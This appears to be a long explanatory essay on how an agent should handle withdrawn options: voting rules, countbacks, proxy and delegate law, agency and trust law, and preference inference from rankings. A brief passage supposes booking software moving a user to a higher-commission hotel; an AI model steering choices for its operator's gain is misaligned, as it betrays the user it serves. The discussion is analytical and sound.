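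When options rarely survive, a real choice is most likely to be between two of them, so every pair in the ranking matters. Grivet Sébert and colleagues point out that the Kemeny ranking is exactly optimal if two options always remain and every pair is equally likely. Lu and Boutilier's proof for independent withdrawals requires each option to be very likely to withdraw. With five voters and three options, each option has to be missing about 97% of the time.

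In practice the choice of ranking may matter less than these conditions suggest. Lu and Boutilier constructed ballots for which the Kemeny ranking causes almost twice as many disagreements as the best ranking when withdrawals are rare. But in their simulations with 8 candidates and 40 voters, it averaged at most 5% more disagreements than the best ranking, whatever the chance of withdrawal. A simple method stayed within 1% of the best. It fills the ranking from the top, always adding the candidate who causes the fewest expected disagreements.

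### When second best is nearly as good

So far, a voter who gets her second choice has counted as no more satisfied than one who gets her last. This can produce odd results. In another of Lu and Boutilier's examples, three voters rank abcd, cbad and dbac. Option b beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, and everyone ranks it second. Yet if each option is missing less than half the time, the best ranking under their measure puts a above b, because b is nobody's first choice.

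Grivet Sébert and colleagues therefore let dissatisfaction grow as a voter gets an option further down her list. They count places either on the original ballot or among the options that remain, and this choice can decide the outcome. Suppose four voters rank the options a, b, c, seven rank them c, a, b, and b then withdraws. Each place down the list adds one point of dissatisfaction.

On the original ballots, the four voters rank c two places below a, their favourite, so choosing c would move them down 8 places in total. The seven voters rank a one place below c, so choosing a would move them down 7 places in total, which makes a the better choice. Once the withdrawn option is removed, c is only one place below a for the four voters. Choosing c would then move them down 4 places in total, while the total for a is still 7, so c is the better choice.

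The first measure supports crossing withdrawn options off the group's result. Grivet Sébert and colleagues prove that if the original places determine the costs, ranking the options once by total cost is optimal however likely each option is to disappear. If each place down adds the same cost, this is the Borda ranking. The result holds because an option's total cost doesn't change when another leaves, so the remaining option with the lowest cost is always the next one on the list. In the board's first example, b therefore stays the winner when c withdraws.

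Which measure to use depends on whether the missing option's place in the rankings is evidence of how strongly people feel. Two board members ranked c between b and a, which may mean that they much prefer b to a, or only that c happened to be on the list. If someone had added five nearly identical hotels between Ana's first and second choices, her ballot would seem to show a far stronger preference for the first over the second, though her feelings about the two would be the same. The original places are good evidence of strength only if the options are spread fairly evenly. Maskin (2020), in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition*, proposes a compromise that allows strength of preference to count but still rules out vote-splitting, in which two popular candidates divide their supporters and let a less popular one win.

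Grivet Sébert and colleagues leave open which measure is better. They suspect that using the original places gives voters more reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who expects only two options to remain available can rank one first and the other last to make her preference between them count for more.

### Which options should the agent check?

If a group votes before anyone checks which options are available, its agent may not need to check them all. Boutilier, Lang and colleagues, in *Robust Winners and Winner Determination Policies under Candidate Uncertainty*, take the correct winner to be the option that wins when the votes are recounted among the available options, and ask how few checks are enough to find it. They call an option a *robust winner* if the agent knows it is available and it would win regardless of which unchecked options turned out to be available.

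In the paper's example, four voters rank the options abc, three rank them bca and two rank them cab, and the group uses plurality. If all three are available, a wins with 4 votes to b's 3 and c's 2. The agent calls a and learns that it is free, but it shouldn't book yet, because if b is full and c is free, c beats a by 5 to 4. The agent should call b next. If b is free, a is a robust winner, meaning that it wins whether or not c is free, so the agent doesn't have to call c.

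Calling b first is slightly better. If b is free, the agent needs only one more call, to a. If a is free, it wins; otherwise b does. If b is full, the agent should call c next, which wins if it is free, whether or not a is. The agent needs a third call only when both b and c are full. If each option is free 90% of the time, starting with b takes 2.01 calls on average, compared with 2.1 when starting with a.

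Boutilier and colleagues simulated votes by 100 people on 10 candidates. The best checking policies needed between 1.1 and 6.7 availability checks on average, instead of 10. They needed the fewest when voters mostly agreed and options were usually available. With random ballots and each option available 90% of the time, plurality needed 5.4 checks. Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head votes, needed 2.2, because the result of a vote between two options doesn't depend on whether a third is available. Some rules consider only the top cycle, the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside it. With these rules, the agent can stop checking options outside the cycle as soon as it finds one member available.

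These savings depend on being able to check an option without committing to it. An agent can ask a restaurant whether it has a table, but a person who accepts an invitation to join a committee expects to join it. Brill, Dindar and colleagues, in *Multiwinner Voting with Possibly Unavailable Candidates*, study groups that must fill several places with invitations they can't take back. In their example a university department wants two new researchers who between them suit its three research groups:

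| Candidate | Groups that want this candidate | Share of the department |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algorithms and machine learning | 3/4 |
| 2 | Cryptography | 1/4 |
| 3 | Algorithms | 3/8 |
| 4 | Machine learning | 3/8 |

Candidates 1 and 2 together suit everyone. If candidate 1 declines, the best pair is 3 and 4, who suit three quarters of the department. But if the department has already hired candidate 2 by then, the best pair it can still hire suits only five eighths. It should therefore invite candidate 1 first, then candidate 2 if candidate 1 accepts or candidate 3 if candidate 1 declines.

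An invitation is *safe* if, however the others reply, some best committee includes the invited person. Brill and colleagues show that, under a mild technical assumption, a voting rule always offers a safe next invitation only if it can build its committee one person at a time, where each choice may depend on who has already joined but not on who else might accept. Some well-known rules cannot build committees this way.

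Suppose a group wants to choose two of four candidates so that every voter approves of at least one. The four voters approve of candidates 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3, respectively. Only two pairs satisfy everyone, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. If candidate 1 accepts and candidate 3 then declines, the group can no longer satisfy everyone, although it could have done so by choosing 2 and 4. Inviting any other candidate first carries the same risk. An agent that fills several places should therefore ask for non-binding replies where it can, or use a rule that has a safe order of invitation.

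### What happens in simulations

Darlington tested whether votes involving a candidate who has withdrawn help identify the best of those who remain. In his simulations, voters and candidates hold positions on two political issues, and each voter ranks the candidates by how close their positions are to hers. The best candidate is the one nearest the average voter.

Darlington studied 10,000 elections with three candidates, in which each candidate beat one rival and lost to the other. The winner was the candidate with the narrowest defeat. Darlington then removed the candidate the winner had beaten, leaving the winner against the opponent who had beaten them. That opponent would always win a recount, but the original winner was nearer the centre in 7,636 of the elections. This is an argument for keeping the announced winner when a losing candidate withdraws.

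The results are less clear when the winner leaves. In another 10,000 circular elections, Darlington removed the winner and compared two methods of choosing between the remaining two candidates. One was a head-to-head recount. The other chose the candidate whose largest defeat, including any defeat by the departed winner, was smaller. The methods disagreed in 5,031 elections, and the second method was right in 2,636 of these, or 52%.

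Darlington also reports that in 100,000 elections without a circle, a different method, based on how narrowly each candidate lost to the departed winner, did far better than a recount. Those figures can't be right, because they show this method disagreeing with both of its rivals in every election. With two candidates remaining, that is possible only if the rivals always agree with each other, but he reports that they disagreed 16,396 times.

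Darlington's larger set of 12 studies suggests when the extra information is useful. Each study covered a million elections in which two finalists had beaten everyone else, and compared a direct vote between the finalists with a method that looked only at their average margins over the losers. When voters judged the candidates accurately, the direct vote was usually right more often in the cases where the methods disagreed. In all six studies where he added random errors to the voters' judgments, the margins over the losers were right more often, by 52% to 59%.

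Votes about missing options may therefore help a hiring committee whose members are all trying, imperfectly, to identify the same good candidate. They are less obviously useful to a family choosing a restaurant, because a daughter who prefers noodles isn't making an error. All of these results also assume that the best option is the one nearest the centre.

### Countback or a new election

Two Australian parliaments, Tasmania's House of Assembly and the Australian Capital Territory's Legislative Assembly, normally fill vacancies between elections by a procedure called a *countback*. Both have several members for each electorate, elected by a form of the single transferable vote. When a member leaves, officials go back to the ballots that elected that member and pass them to the voters' next choices among the unsuccessful candidates who are willing to serve.

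In a countback, officials recount only the ballots that elected the departing member, because that member may have represented a minority. Suppose a club of 100 people elects two representatives, one supported by 60 members and the other by the remaining 40. If the second resigns, a countback gives the seat to those 40 members' next choice. In a new election for the seat, all 100 members would vote, and the larger group could take both seats.

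A new election lets new candidates stand and records what voters want now, whereas the ballots in a countback may be several years old. A countback also fails if none of the unsuccessful candidates still wants the job. But a countback costs little, voters don't have to vote again, and no one can time a resignation to take advantage of a swing in public opinion.

A household or small board can either recount the old ballots or ask everyone again. Recounting makes sense if the vote was recent, no attractive new option has appeared and the withdrawal gives members no new information about the remaining options. If a family ranked five restaurants last night and two are full tonight, those ballots are good enough. If a board's preferred builder has gone bankrupt because the price of steel doubled, the members may want to reconsider all the bids.

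### What should the agent store?

The agent should store each member's ballot as well as the group's result, so that it can work out the result again under the same rule or another one. It can't recover the ballots from the result alone. For example, an agent that knows only that the board ranked the options "a, b, c" can't tell that most members prefer c to b.

Members may not want an agent to record how each of them voted. The agent could instead record how many people prefer each option to each of the others, which takes 45 comparisons for ten options. These totals are enough to rerun a Borda count or any head-to-head vote after a withdrawal. They aren't enough for plurality or the single transferable vote when three or more options remain, because those rules depend on which option is first on each ballot. In a family of three, the totals may still reveal who voted for what.

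The agent also needs the group's voting rule, including how to break ties and what to do if an option withdraws. The group should settle this before it votes, because once an option has withdrawn, members can work out which procedure favours them. The board in the first example would probably split 3 to 2 over whether to recount.

A reasonable default is to keep the winner if only losing options have withdrawn, and to recount the ballots without the winner if it has withdrawn. Keeping the winner respects the group's decision and gives losing candidates no reason to withdraw tactically. If the winner withdraws, the group no longer has a decision to respect, and the old second place may reflect the winner's presence more than members' views of the remaining options. A group that fills several seats to represent different members should use a countback instead, so that a minority doesn't lose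 its seat when its representative leaves.

The ballots should also show what each member would refuse. Members can show this by ranking "none of these" along with the other options. It can't withdraw, so it stays in every recount, and if it wins, the agent should stop. The more options are likely to disappear, the more each member should rank. If members vote through delegates, the stored ballots may not decide the outcome, because the delegates may be free to choose again once their candidate withdraws.

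## What may a proxy or delegate do when the named candidate is gone?

Groups often send someone to vote on their behalf for a particular candidate. If the candidate dies or withdraws before the vote, this agent must either choose a replacement or consult the group. Companies, political parties and courts handle this very differently.

### Company votes

Shareholders of US companies elect the directors, but most don't attend the meeting where the vote takes place. They fill in a proxy card, which authorizes someone else, called a *proxy*, to vote their shares. The company's board usually picks the proxies, even though its own members are often the candidates.

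The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these votes. Its Rule 14a-4, reproduced on FindLaw, requires a proxy to follow any choice the shareholder has marked. Paragraph (c)(5) allows a card to give the proxy discretion to vote for someone else if the original nominee "is unable to serve or for good cause will not serve". Paragraph (d)(1) bars a proxy from filling any seat for which shareholders were never given a nominee who had agreed to stand and to serve if elected. A card gives the proxy authority only for the next annual meeting.

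Without these conditions, a board could list a respected public figure who never meant to serve, collect votes from people who trust that name, and use them to elect someone else.

The law firm Latham & Watkins (2015) considered what happens when a director nominee withdraws after the company has sent out its proxy cards. If the board removes the empty seat, the company disregards votes for the departed nominee and counts the rest, so shareholders don't need to vote again. If the board names a replacement, the old cards normally give no authority to vote for the new nominee. The company has to send out new cards and may have to postpone the meeting to give shareholders time to return them. Most companies would still count the old votes for the other nominees.

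The company can skip sending new cards only if the nominee left for a reason covered by paragraph (c)(5) and the old cards expressly gave the proxy discretion. A nominee who has fallen seriously ill is clearly unable to serve. It is less clear whether one who has taken a better job has "good cause" not to serve, because the rule doesn't define the phrase.

A shareholder who opposes the board, known as a dissident, may nominate rival candidates. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2021, each side must list everyone's candidates on its card, called a universal proxy card. The dissident must name its candidates well before the meeting. According to the staff answers in the SEC's *Proxy Rules and Schedules 14A/14C* (2025), it may not name more candidates than there are seats and choose among them later, but it may name clearly labeled alternates in case someone withdraws.

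A dissident may also abandon its campaign after shareholders have received cards listing its candidates. The SEC's 2021 release in the Federal Register requires the company to explain in advance how it will treat votes for those candidates if the dissident abandons its campaign. If the dissident misses its filing deadline, the company may send a new card listing only its own nominees.

Suppose there are seven seats and a shareholder marks only five names on her proxy card. The SEC staff says the proxy may not use her other two votes. If she marks nine names, the proxy can't vote her shares in the election of directors at all, though a broker may contact her to correct the card. If she signs the card without marking any names, the proxy may follow the recommendations of whoever sent the card, provided it said so in bold type.

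Ana's list of three hotels is like the card with five names, because she has made a choice that doesn't authorize a fourth hotel. A blank card is more like telling the agent to book something suitable.

Adding candidates disrupts a vote more than removing them does. Suppose a company leaves a dissident's candidates off its proxy card because it considers their nominations invalid, and a court then rules them valid. The SEC staff's position is that the company must discard the cards it has already received and send out new ones, delaying the meeting if necessary. That position fits contraction consistency, which says that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen from a smaller set that includes it, but doesn't say the reverse. A shareholder who voted for all seven of the board's nominees when nobody else was on the card may have preferred some of the dissident's candidates.

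If a proposal changes after shareholders have voted, Latham & Watkins advise that the earlier votes stand unless the change is so fundamental that relying on them would be unreasonable. In their example, a company asks shareholders to approve a plan for paying staff in shares and share options. An advisory firm recommends voting against the plan because it would let the board reprice the options without shareholder approval. The board then amends the plan to require approval for some repricings. Votes already cast count for or against the amended plan, and the company tells shareholders how to change their votes.

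Counting earlier votes on the amended plan works well for people who voted in favour, since the change gives them more control. But someone who voted against the plan because of the repricing clause may now support it, and her old vote still counts against it unless she reads the notice and votes again. If the change had given the board more power instead, the votes in favour would have been the unreliable ones. A wholly new proposal always requires a new proxy card.

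### The 2024 Democratic convention

US parties nominate presidential candidates at national conventions, where delegates vote. Candidates win most of these delegates through state primaries. By the summer of 2024, President Joe Biden had won the great majority of the Democrats' 3,770 pledged delegates. He withdrew on July 21, a few weeks after a debate that raised doubts about his mental acuity.

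The Democratic Party's Rule 13.J told pledged delegates to "in all good conscience reflect the sentiments of those who elected them". Crupi, in *A Democratic Delegate's Duty* (2025), traces this wording to the 1980 convention. That year the party bound delegates to their candidate on the first ballot unless he released them in writing, and he could replace any who tried to defect. Critics called this the Robot Rule. After the party lost the election, a commission under Governor Jim Hunt of North Carolina recommended the looser wording, which carries no penalty. Hunt wanted conventions to be able to respond to changing circumstances and make "a reasoned choice" when the voters' mandate was unclear.

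The Republicans still bind their delegates for at least one ballot, but only while the candidate remains in the race.

The Democratic delegates settled on a replacement for Biden in about 32 hours. News of his withdrawal broke at around 2 p.m. on July 21, and at 9:48 p.m. the next day the Associated Press reported that Vice President Kamala Harris had enough delegates to win. Two days before the withdrawal, about 50 state party leaders had agreed to press their delegates to endorse Harris if Biden left, according to Brookings' *How did Kamala Harris wrap up the Democratic nomination in 32 hours?* (2024). Tennessee's delegation endorsed her first, with 70 delegates backing her unanimously on a video call. Twenty-five states had endorsed her by the end of July 22. Delegates later made the nomination official in an online vote that listed no other candidate.

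State leaders consulted the delegates, but nobody asked the primary voters again. Commentators had proposed a "mini primary", but the leaders thought it could not be organized in time. No serious rival to Harris had come forward.

The delegates had some evidence of what voters wanted. In one poll before Biden withdrew, 79% of Democrats said they would approve of Harris as the nominee if he dropped out. In another, which asked Democrats and independents to rank possible replacements, she won easily. Biden also endorsed her shortly after he withdrew.

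Crupi points out several weaknesses in this evidence. The polls covered the whole country, whereas each delegate represented a state or district. They also surveyed Democrats in general, many of whom had not voted for Biden in the primaries. In Hawaii, for example, he won only 66% of the party's primary vote. Florida's party had cancelled its primary and given him all 224 of its delegates, so those delegates had no primary voters to represent. Biden's endorsement is also weak evidence, because he faced no serious competition and people may have voted for him without sharing his views on a successor.

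### What did the delegates owe their voters?

Many delegates, journalists and scholars thought that Rule 13.J left delegates free to vote for anyone. The party's own lawyer told a committee that delegates were free "to vote their conscience", and Brookings describes the rule as a loophole. Crupi argues instead that the rule requires delegates to represent what their voters want now, even if that has changed since the primary.

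He first argues from the grammar that "in all good conscience" describes how delegates should reflect their voters' sentiments, so they must still reflect them, just as someone told to negotiate in good faith must still negotiate. He also argues that the word "sentiments" matters, because if the drafters had wanted to hold delegates to the primary result, they could have used the party's existing phrase "expressed presidential choice", which officials had tied to the time of a delegate's election.

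Crupi thinks a delegate should normally represent only the people who voted for the delegate's candidate. Suppose a candidate wins 20% of a district's vote and receives a share of its delegates. If those delegates had to represent everyone in the district, they would probably have to support the candidate who won the other 80%, leaving the minority unrepresented. Australia's countbacks protect minorities in the same way.

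He also distinguishes voters' sentiments from their preferences. Some Democrats wanted Biden to stay because they thought he had the best chance of winning in November. If a delegate had good evidence that another candidate had a better chance, supporting that candidate might reflect what these voters cared about, even though they had asked for Biden. But the delegate would need evidence that winning was what mattered to the voters, not just to the delegate.

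Crupi concludes that, by this standard, the delegates were probably right to choose Harris, though many did so for the wrong reasons. Several told reporters that they supported her for her policies, her experience or her chances of winning, and none of them mentioned what their voters wanted.

One objection to Crupi's reading is that it leaves "in all good conscience" with little effect, while lawyers usually assume that every phrase in a rule has a purpose. Crupi replies that the phrase shows that the duty rests on conscience alone, and that it protects delegates who try honestly but have little information. Another objection is that people often say they "cannot in good conscience" do something, which suggests a right to refuse. He answers that rules that create such a right usually do so explicitly. A delegate who can't bear to support the voters' choice can resign and let an alternate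 vote.

Other parts of the rules are harder to explain away. One allows delegates to vote for "the candidate of their choice", even if nobody has formally nominated that person. Crupi suggests that this only widens the field of candidates, perhaps as a leftover from earlier rules, but he can only guess at the drafters' intentions. The phrase "those who elected them" could also be read literally to mean the people who picked the individual delegates, often at a small local meeting. One California delegate won with 11 votes. Crupi prefers a reading that includes primary voters, partly because he thinks a handful of friends and relatives shouldn't decide a presidential nomination.

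The most practical objection is that the duty may rule out very little. Crupi imagines that Biden is still running and that about 70% of respondents in a national poll want him to withdraw. A delegate talks to ten Biden voters at a local fair. Four want Harris, two want Biden to withdraw but have no favourite, two are torn and two want him to stay. Crupi thinks the delegate should probably support Harris, but could stick with Biden in good conscience. If the same evidence permits either vote, the duty mainly affects which reasons a delegate may act on.

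His argument is stronger for the period after Biden withdrew. Before then, a delegate who switched would have been overriding an actual vote because of opinion polls. Once Biden was out, nobody could carry out that vote, and someone's judgment had to replace it. The delegates had their seats because voters had chosen Biden, which is a good reason for delegates to follow the voters' judgment rather than their own.

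### Horace Greeley's electors

Americans formally choose their president through electors, whom each state appoints after the popular vote. In 1872 Horace Greeley, the Democratic candidate, lost the election to Ulysses S. Grant and died before the electors met. Of the 66 electors from the states Greeley had won, 63 voted for other people. Thomas Hendricks of Indiana received 42 of these votes, Greeley's running mate, Benjamin Gratz Brown, received 18, and two other men shared three. The other three electors, all from Georgia, voted for Greeley, and Congress refused to count their votes.

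The scattered votes didn't matter because Grant had already won. If Greeley had won, the same split could have cost his party the presidency, because a candidate needs a majority of the electoral votes. That could have happened even if each elector had chosen someone his own voters would accept. Agents who share a task may therefore need to agree on a replacement as well as work out what their principals want. The Democratic state leaders arranged such an agreement in 2024, although the speed left little room for anyone to propose a different candidate.

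### What *Chiafalo* left open

The candidate in the Supreme Court case *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020) was alive. Three Washington State electors had pledged to vote for Hillary Clinton in 2016 but voted for Colin Powell instead, hoping that electors pledged to Donald Trump would also break their pledges and deny him a majority. The state fined them $1,000 each.

The justices upheld the fines. They reasoned that the Constitution lets states decide how to appoint electors and set conditions on the appointment, and that electors had almost always voted as expected. At the time, 32 states and the District of Columbia required electors to vote for their party's candidate. Fifteen states enforced this with penalties, usually by replacing the elector.

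The three electors pointed out that electors had cast about 180 "faithless" votes since the founding. The Supreme Court replied that this was out of more than 23,000, and that over a third of the 180 dated from 1872. "Faithless" is an odd word for those 1872 votes, because the electors' candidate had died and they could have kept their pledges only by voting for him anyway.

Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, noted in a footnote that some states, including California and Indiana, already release electors whose candidate has died. She expected other states to do the same. She added that the decision gave states no permission to hold electors to a dead candidate, because the case didn't raise the question of whether they could.

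This leaves open whether a released elector may vote for anyone or a state could require a vote for the party's chosen replacement. The reasoning about conditions of appointment might support such a requirement. The footnote also doesn't cover a candidate who falls into a coma or withdraws after the election.

Rosin's *A History of Elector Discretion* quotes a 1932 House committee report which concluded that electors would be free to choose a president if their nominee died before they voted. The committee therefore saw no need to amend the Constitution for that case. The Twentieth Amendment, which it was working on, covers later deaths. If the president-elect dies before taking office, the vice president-elect, whom the electors have already chosen, becomes president.

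The report is better evidence that electors may choose freely after their candidate dies than that they have always had discretion. They could have that freedom and still have a duty to support a candidate who is alive. Rosin, who criticizes the *Chiafalo* decision, reads the report as support for the broader claim.

Kagan also compared the Constitution with Maryland's 1776 constitution, under which voters picked electors who chose the state's senators. These electors swore to choose the people they believed best qualified "in their judgment and conscience". That wording gives the decision to the elector. The Democrats' rule also mentions conscience, but it directs delegates to reflect their voters' sentiments, which supports Crupi's reading.

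### Agency law and emergencies

Most agents have no rule for their exact situation and must rely on the general law of agency. Under the American Law Institute's third Restatement, the test is the agent's reasonable understanding when it acts, so an agent booking for Ana must consider that A is now full. If it knows she wants a bed near her meeting, it can use that aim to interpret "book A".

The Institute's second Restatement, from 1958, has a rule for emergencies in which something unforeseen happens, the instructions don't cover it and the agent can't practicably reach the principal. The agent may then do what it reasonably believes is necessary to protect the principal from a substantial loss.

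Suppose Ana is on a plane and B has the last free room in town. She would have nowhere to sleep if the agent waited, so the agent may book B. The rule would not let the agent spend $200 on D just because she might enjoy the shorter walk, since missing a small pleasure isn't a substantial loss.

The agent also has to try to reach the principal. In *Springer v Great Western Railway*, an English case reported in 1921, a storm and a strike delayed a railway company's shipment of tomatoes, which began to spoil. The company sold them locally without contacting the owner. The court held it liable because it could have first asked the owner, who might have agreed to the sale but had the right to decide.

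Agents must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. An agent who substitutes another option without saying so will usually breach this duty, even if the choice was good. A principal can approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Ana might accept the booking for D, but if she refuses, the agent may have to bear the cost.

### Gifts that fail and gifts that courts redirect

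When the principal has died, nobody can ask what they would have wanted. The law has two contrasting defaults for gifts in this position.

Suppose a man's will leaves his piano to his niece, but he sells it before he dies. Under the traditional rule, called *ademption*, the gift fails. The niece receives neither another piano nor the money from the sale, whatever her uncle would have wanted. Some US states have softened this rule. Under the Uniform Probate Code, a model law that states can adopt, if he had bought a replacement piano, she would receive it.

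If the purpose of a charitable trust becomes impossible, a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose under the doctrine of *cy près*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a Massachusetts court considered a bequest for persuading the public to end slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment had by then abolished slavery, so the court redirected the money to help people who had been enslaved. Traditionally, courts did this only if the donor had a broader charitable aim, though many modern laws presume one.

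Finding a better use for the money is not enough to justify departing from a donor's instructions. Beryl Buck left a fortune for charitable purposes in Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. The gift grew far larger than expected, and the foundation that managed it asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a California court refused, because the money could still serve its purpose in Marin. An agent that followed this approach would book B when A was full, even if it had just discovered that F was cheaper and closer.

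The two defaults differ partly because of when the loss usually happens. The uncle was alive when he sold the piano and could have changed his will. He may have sold it because he no longer wanted his niece to have it. A charitable purpose often fails long after the donor's death, when nobody can revise the gift.

A charitable trust also has a stated purpose, which a court can use to judge whether another use is similar. A will that leaves "my piano to my niece" doesn't show whether the testator wanted her to have music lessons, a valuable object or a reminder of him, and each aim would call for a different substitute.

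### Why the rules differ

These institutions also face different consequences if nobody picks a replacement.

| What is lost | Could the principals decide again in time? | If nobody picks a replacement | Who picks one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nominee for director | Yes, if the company delays the meeting | A seat stays empty or disappears | The board, but shareholders usually have to vote again |
| The Democratic nominee in 2024 | Not in practice | The party has no candidate | The delegates |
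| Greeley in 1872 | No | The votes are wasted | Each elector |
| The piano | No | Other heirs receive the money | Nobody |
| A charitable purpose | No | The money may go to the donor's heirs | A court |

Agents tend to get more freedom when their principals can't decide again and doing nothing would be harmful. A company can run for a while with one fewer director, but a party can't contest an election without a candidate. In the niece's case, her uncle can't decide again, but his money still goes to people who inherit under his will or by law, so a court has less reason to invent a substitute.

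The agent's own interests matter too. A board that could freely replace nominees would be using shareholders' votes to choose its own colleagues. Charitable trustees might prefer projects they find more interesting, which is a good reason to make them go to court. The 2024 delegates had less supervision, and as party activists they may have wanted different things from ordinary voters.

Ana's agent is usually less justified than a delegate in choosing on its own, because it can often reach her in minutes. If it can't, and she has left no standing instructions, the harm from doing nothing may justify booking B. But if a booking company earns a larger commission at D than at B, it has a conflict of interest much like the board's. Ana then has reason to want a say before the company's software moves her to D, even if the software predicts her tastes well.

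## What does an old ranking say about options it never included?

When A, B and C are full and only D, F and G have rooms, the deletion rule gives Ana's agent nothing to book. Her ranking can still help, because the new hotels also have prices and walking times. The agent can estimate from the ranking how much she cares about price and walking time, then use those estimates to compare D, F and G.

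### What is a minute worth to Ana?

Suppose Ana cares only about price and walking time, and an extra minute on foot bothers her as much as paying another w dollars. Her utility function is then:

utility = −price − w × minutes

Each comparison on her list limits what w can be. A costs $30 more than B and saves her 10 minutes, so she prefers A only if w is above $3 a minute. B costs $30 more than C and saves 15 minutes, so she prefers B only if w is above $2 a minute, which the agent already knew from the first comparison.

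The same arithmetic works for the new hotels:

| Comparison | Extra cost | Minutes saved | Holds if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | $30 | 10 | $3.00 |
| B over C | $30 | 15 | $2.00 |
| D over G | $30 | 22 | $1.36 |
| D over F | $70 | 9 | $7.78 |

The agent can rule out G even without Ana's ranking, because F is both cheaper and closer. Her ranking shows that w is above $3 a minute, which also puts D ahead of G, since D beats G at any w above $1.36. But D beats F only if w is above about $7.78, so the ranking doesn't settle which of those two she would prefer. F is better by $25 if w is $5, and D is better by $20 if w is $10.

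Ana's ranking sets no upper limit on w because she put the closest and most expensive hotel first. If she had put B first, w would have to be between $2 and $3, and F would be the clear choice.

The formula also partly shows which new options fall above her acceptability line. F is cheaper and closer than B, so if she would accept B, she should accept F. D beats C at any w above $2.96, so if she would accept even C, she should accept D. If she would accept only A, the agent can't be sure she would accept either F or D, since F beats A only if w is below about $7.14 and D beats A only if w is above $10.

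All this assumes that an extra dollar always matters the same amount, and so does an extra minute. That is fairly safe for F, whose price and walking time fall within the range of the hotels Ana ranked, but D is more expensive and closer than any of them. Her employer may refuse to pay more than $190, or she may not care whether a walk takes five minutes or three, and her ranking can't show either.

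### Attributes the ranking can't reveal

Suppose A, B, C and D all serve breakfast, but F doesn't. If breakfast is worth b dollars to Ana, it adds b to the utility of every hotel on her list, so her ranking would be the same whatever b is. But b now affects the choice between D and F, because D is better if 9w + b is above 70. If w is $5 a minute, D is better if breakfast is worth more than $25 to her.

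Attributes that vary together cause a similar problem. If A is also the quietest of the three hotels and C the noisiest, Ana may have been choosing quiet rooms rather than short walks. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) mentions a program that seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs. It was really detecting chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition, so it was useless for diagnosis.

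Researchers have studied this problem with CoinRun, a video game in which a program earns points by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it afterward, the program often missed the coin and ran to the end instead. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the program to find them anywhere.

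Similarly, one well-chosen comparison could help Ana's agent. If she once chose a noisy hotel near a meeting over a quiet one farther away at the same price, being close probably matters more to her than quiet. Without evidence like that, the agent should keep both explanations in mind.

### Allowing for mistakes

So far the agent has treated Ana's ranking as exact. But if she made the list in a hurry, she might have put A above B even though w is really $2. To allow for this, the agent needs a model of how people make mistakes.

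In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that the probability of choosing an option is its value divided by the total value of all the available options:

P(x from S) = v(x) / (sum of v(y) for every y in S)

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that this rule is equivalent to the multinomial logit model, which economists use extensively. In that model, v(x) is exp(β × utility of x), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, she chooses at random. With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

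P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (utility of A − utility of B)))

Suppose β is 0.05 per dollar, so when one hotel is worth $20 more to Ana than another, she picks it 73% of the time. Before seeing her ranking, the agent assigns equal probability to w being $2, $5 or $10. It then treats the ranking as two choices, A from all three hotels and B from the remaining two. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies each starting probability by the chance that someone with that w would produce Ana's ranking, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

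| w | Probability before | Chance of ranking A, B, C | Probability after | D's advantage over F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 33% | 12% | 7% | −$52 |
| $5 | 33% | 64% | 37% | −$25 |
| $10 | 33% | 97% | 56% | +$20 |

The agent now thinks there is a 56% chance that D is the better hotel. But booking F is better by about $1.60 on average, because booking D by mistake costs more than booking F by mistake.

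This result depends heavily on the agent's starting assumptions about w. If the highest value it considered possible had been $20 instead of $10, D would have been the better option by about $50 on average. The ranking is strong evidence against low values of w but hardly distinguishes between high ones, so the agent needs other evidence to judge how likely each high value is, such as Ana's past bookings or other travellers' choices.

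The method extends to more attributes. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) compares language models with an ideal assistant that uses it to recommend flights. The assistant starts with probabilities for how much the user cares about departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and updates them after every choice the user makes.

### The trouble with near copies

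Under Luce's rule, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is available. The rule fails when some of the options are nearly identical. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* works through the standard example, in which a commuter is equally likely to drive or take the bus. The bus company then paints some of its buses red and the rest blue. If the model treats red and blue buses as separate options, the predicted chance of driving falls from a half to a third, even though the paint gives the commuter no reason to drive less.

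*Debreu's choice model* traces the example to the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 criticism of Luce. *Random Utility Models 2*, a set of lecture slides, credits the buses to McFadden and gives Debreu a different case, in which someone is equally likely to choose a trip to Rome or a trip to Paris. She would always take Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone, but adding the dollar to the Paris trip hardly affects her choice between Paris and Rome. Luce's rule can't fit all three facts, because if Paris and Rome have equal value, anything certain to beat Paris must also be certain to beat Rome.

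An agent can make the same mistake when an option disappears. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive, a quarter take red buses and a quarter take blue ones. An agent that fits Luce's rule to these figures gives the car twice the value of each kind of bus. If the red buses stop running, it predicts that two thirds of commuters will drive. But the red-bus riders would take the blue buses, and half of the commuters would still drive.

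Near copies can also distort what the agent learns about Ana. Under the model above, she is about 1.9 times as likely to pick A over B at $5 a minute as at $2. If B appears under four names on the search page, the ratio rises to about 3.1, as though she had rejected four separate hotels.

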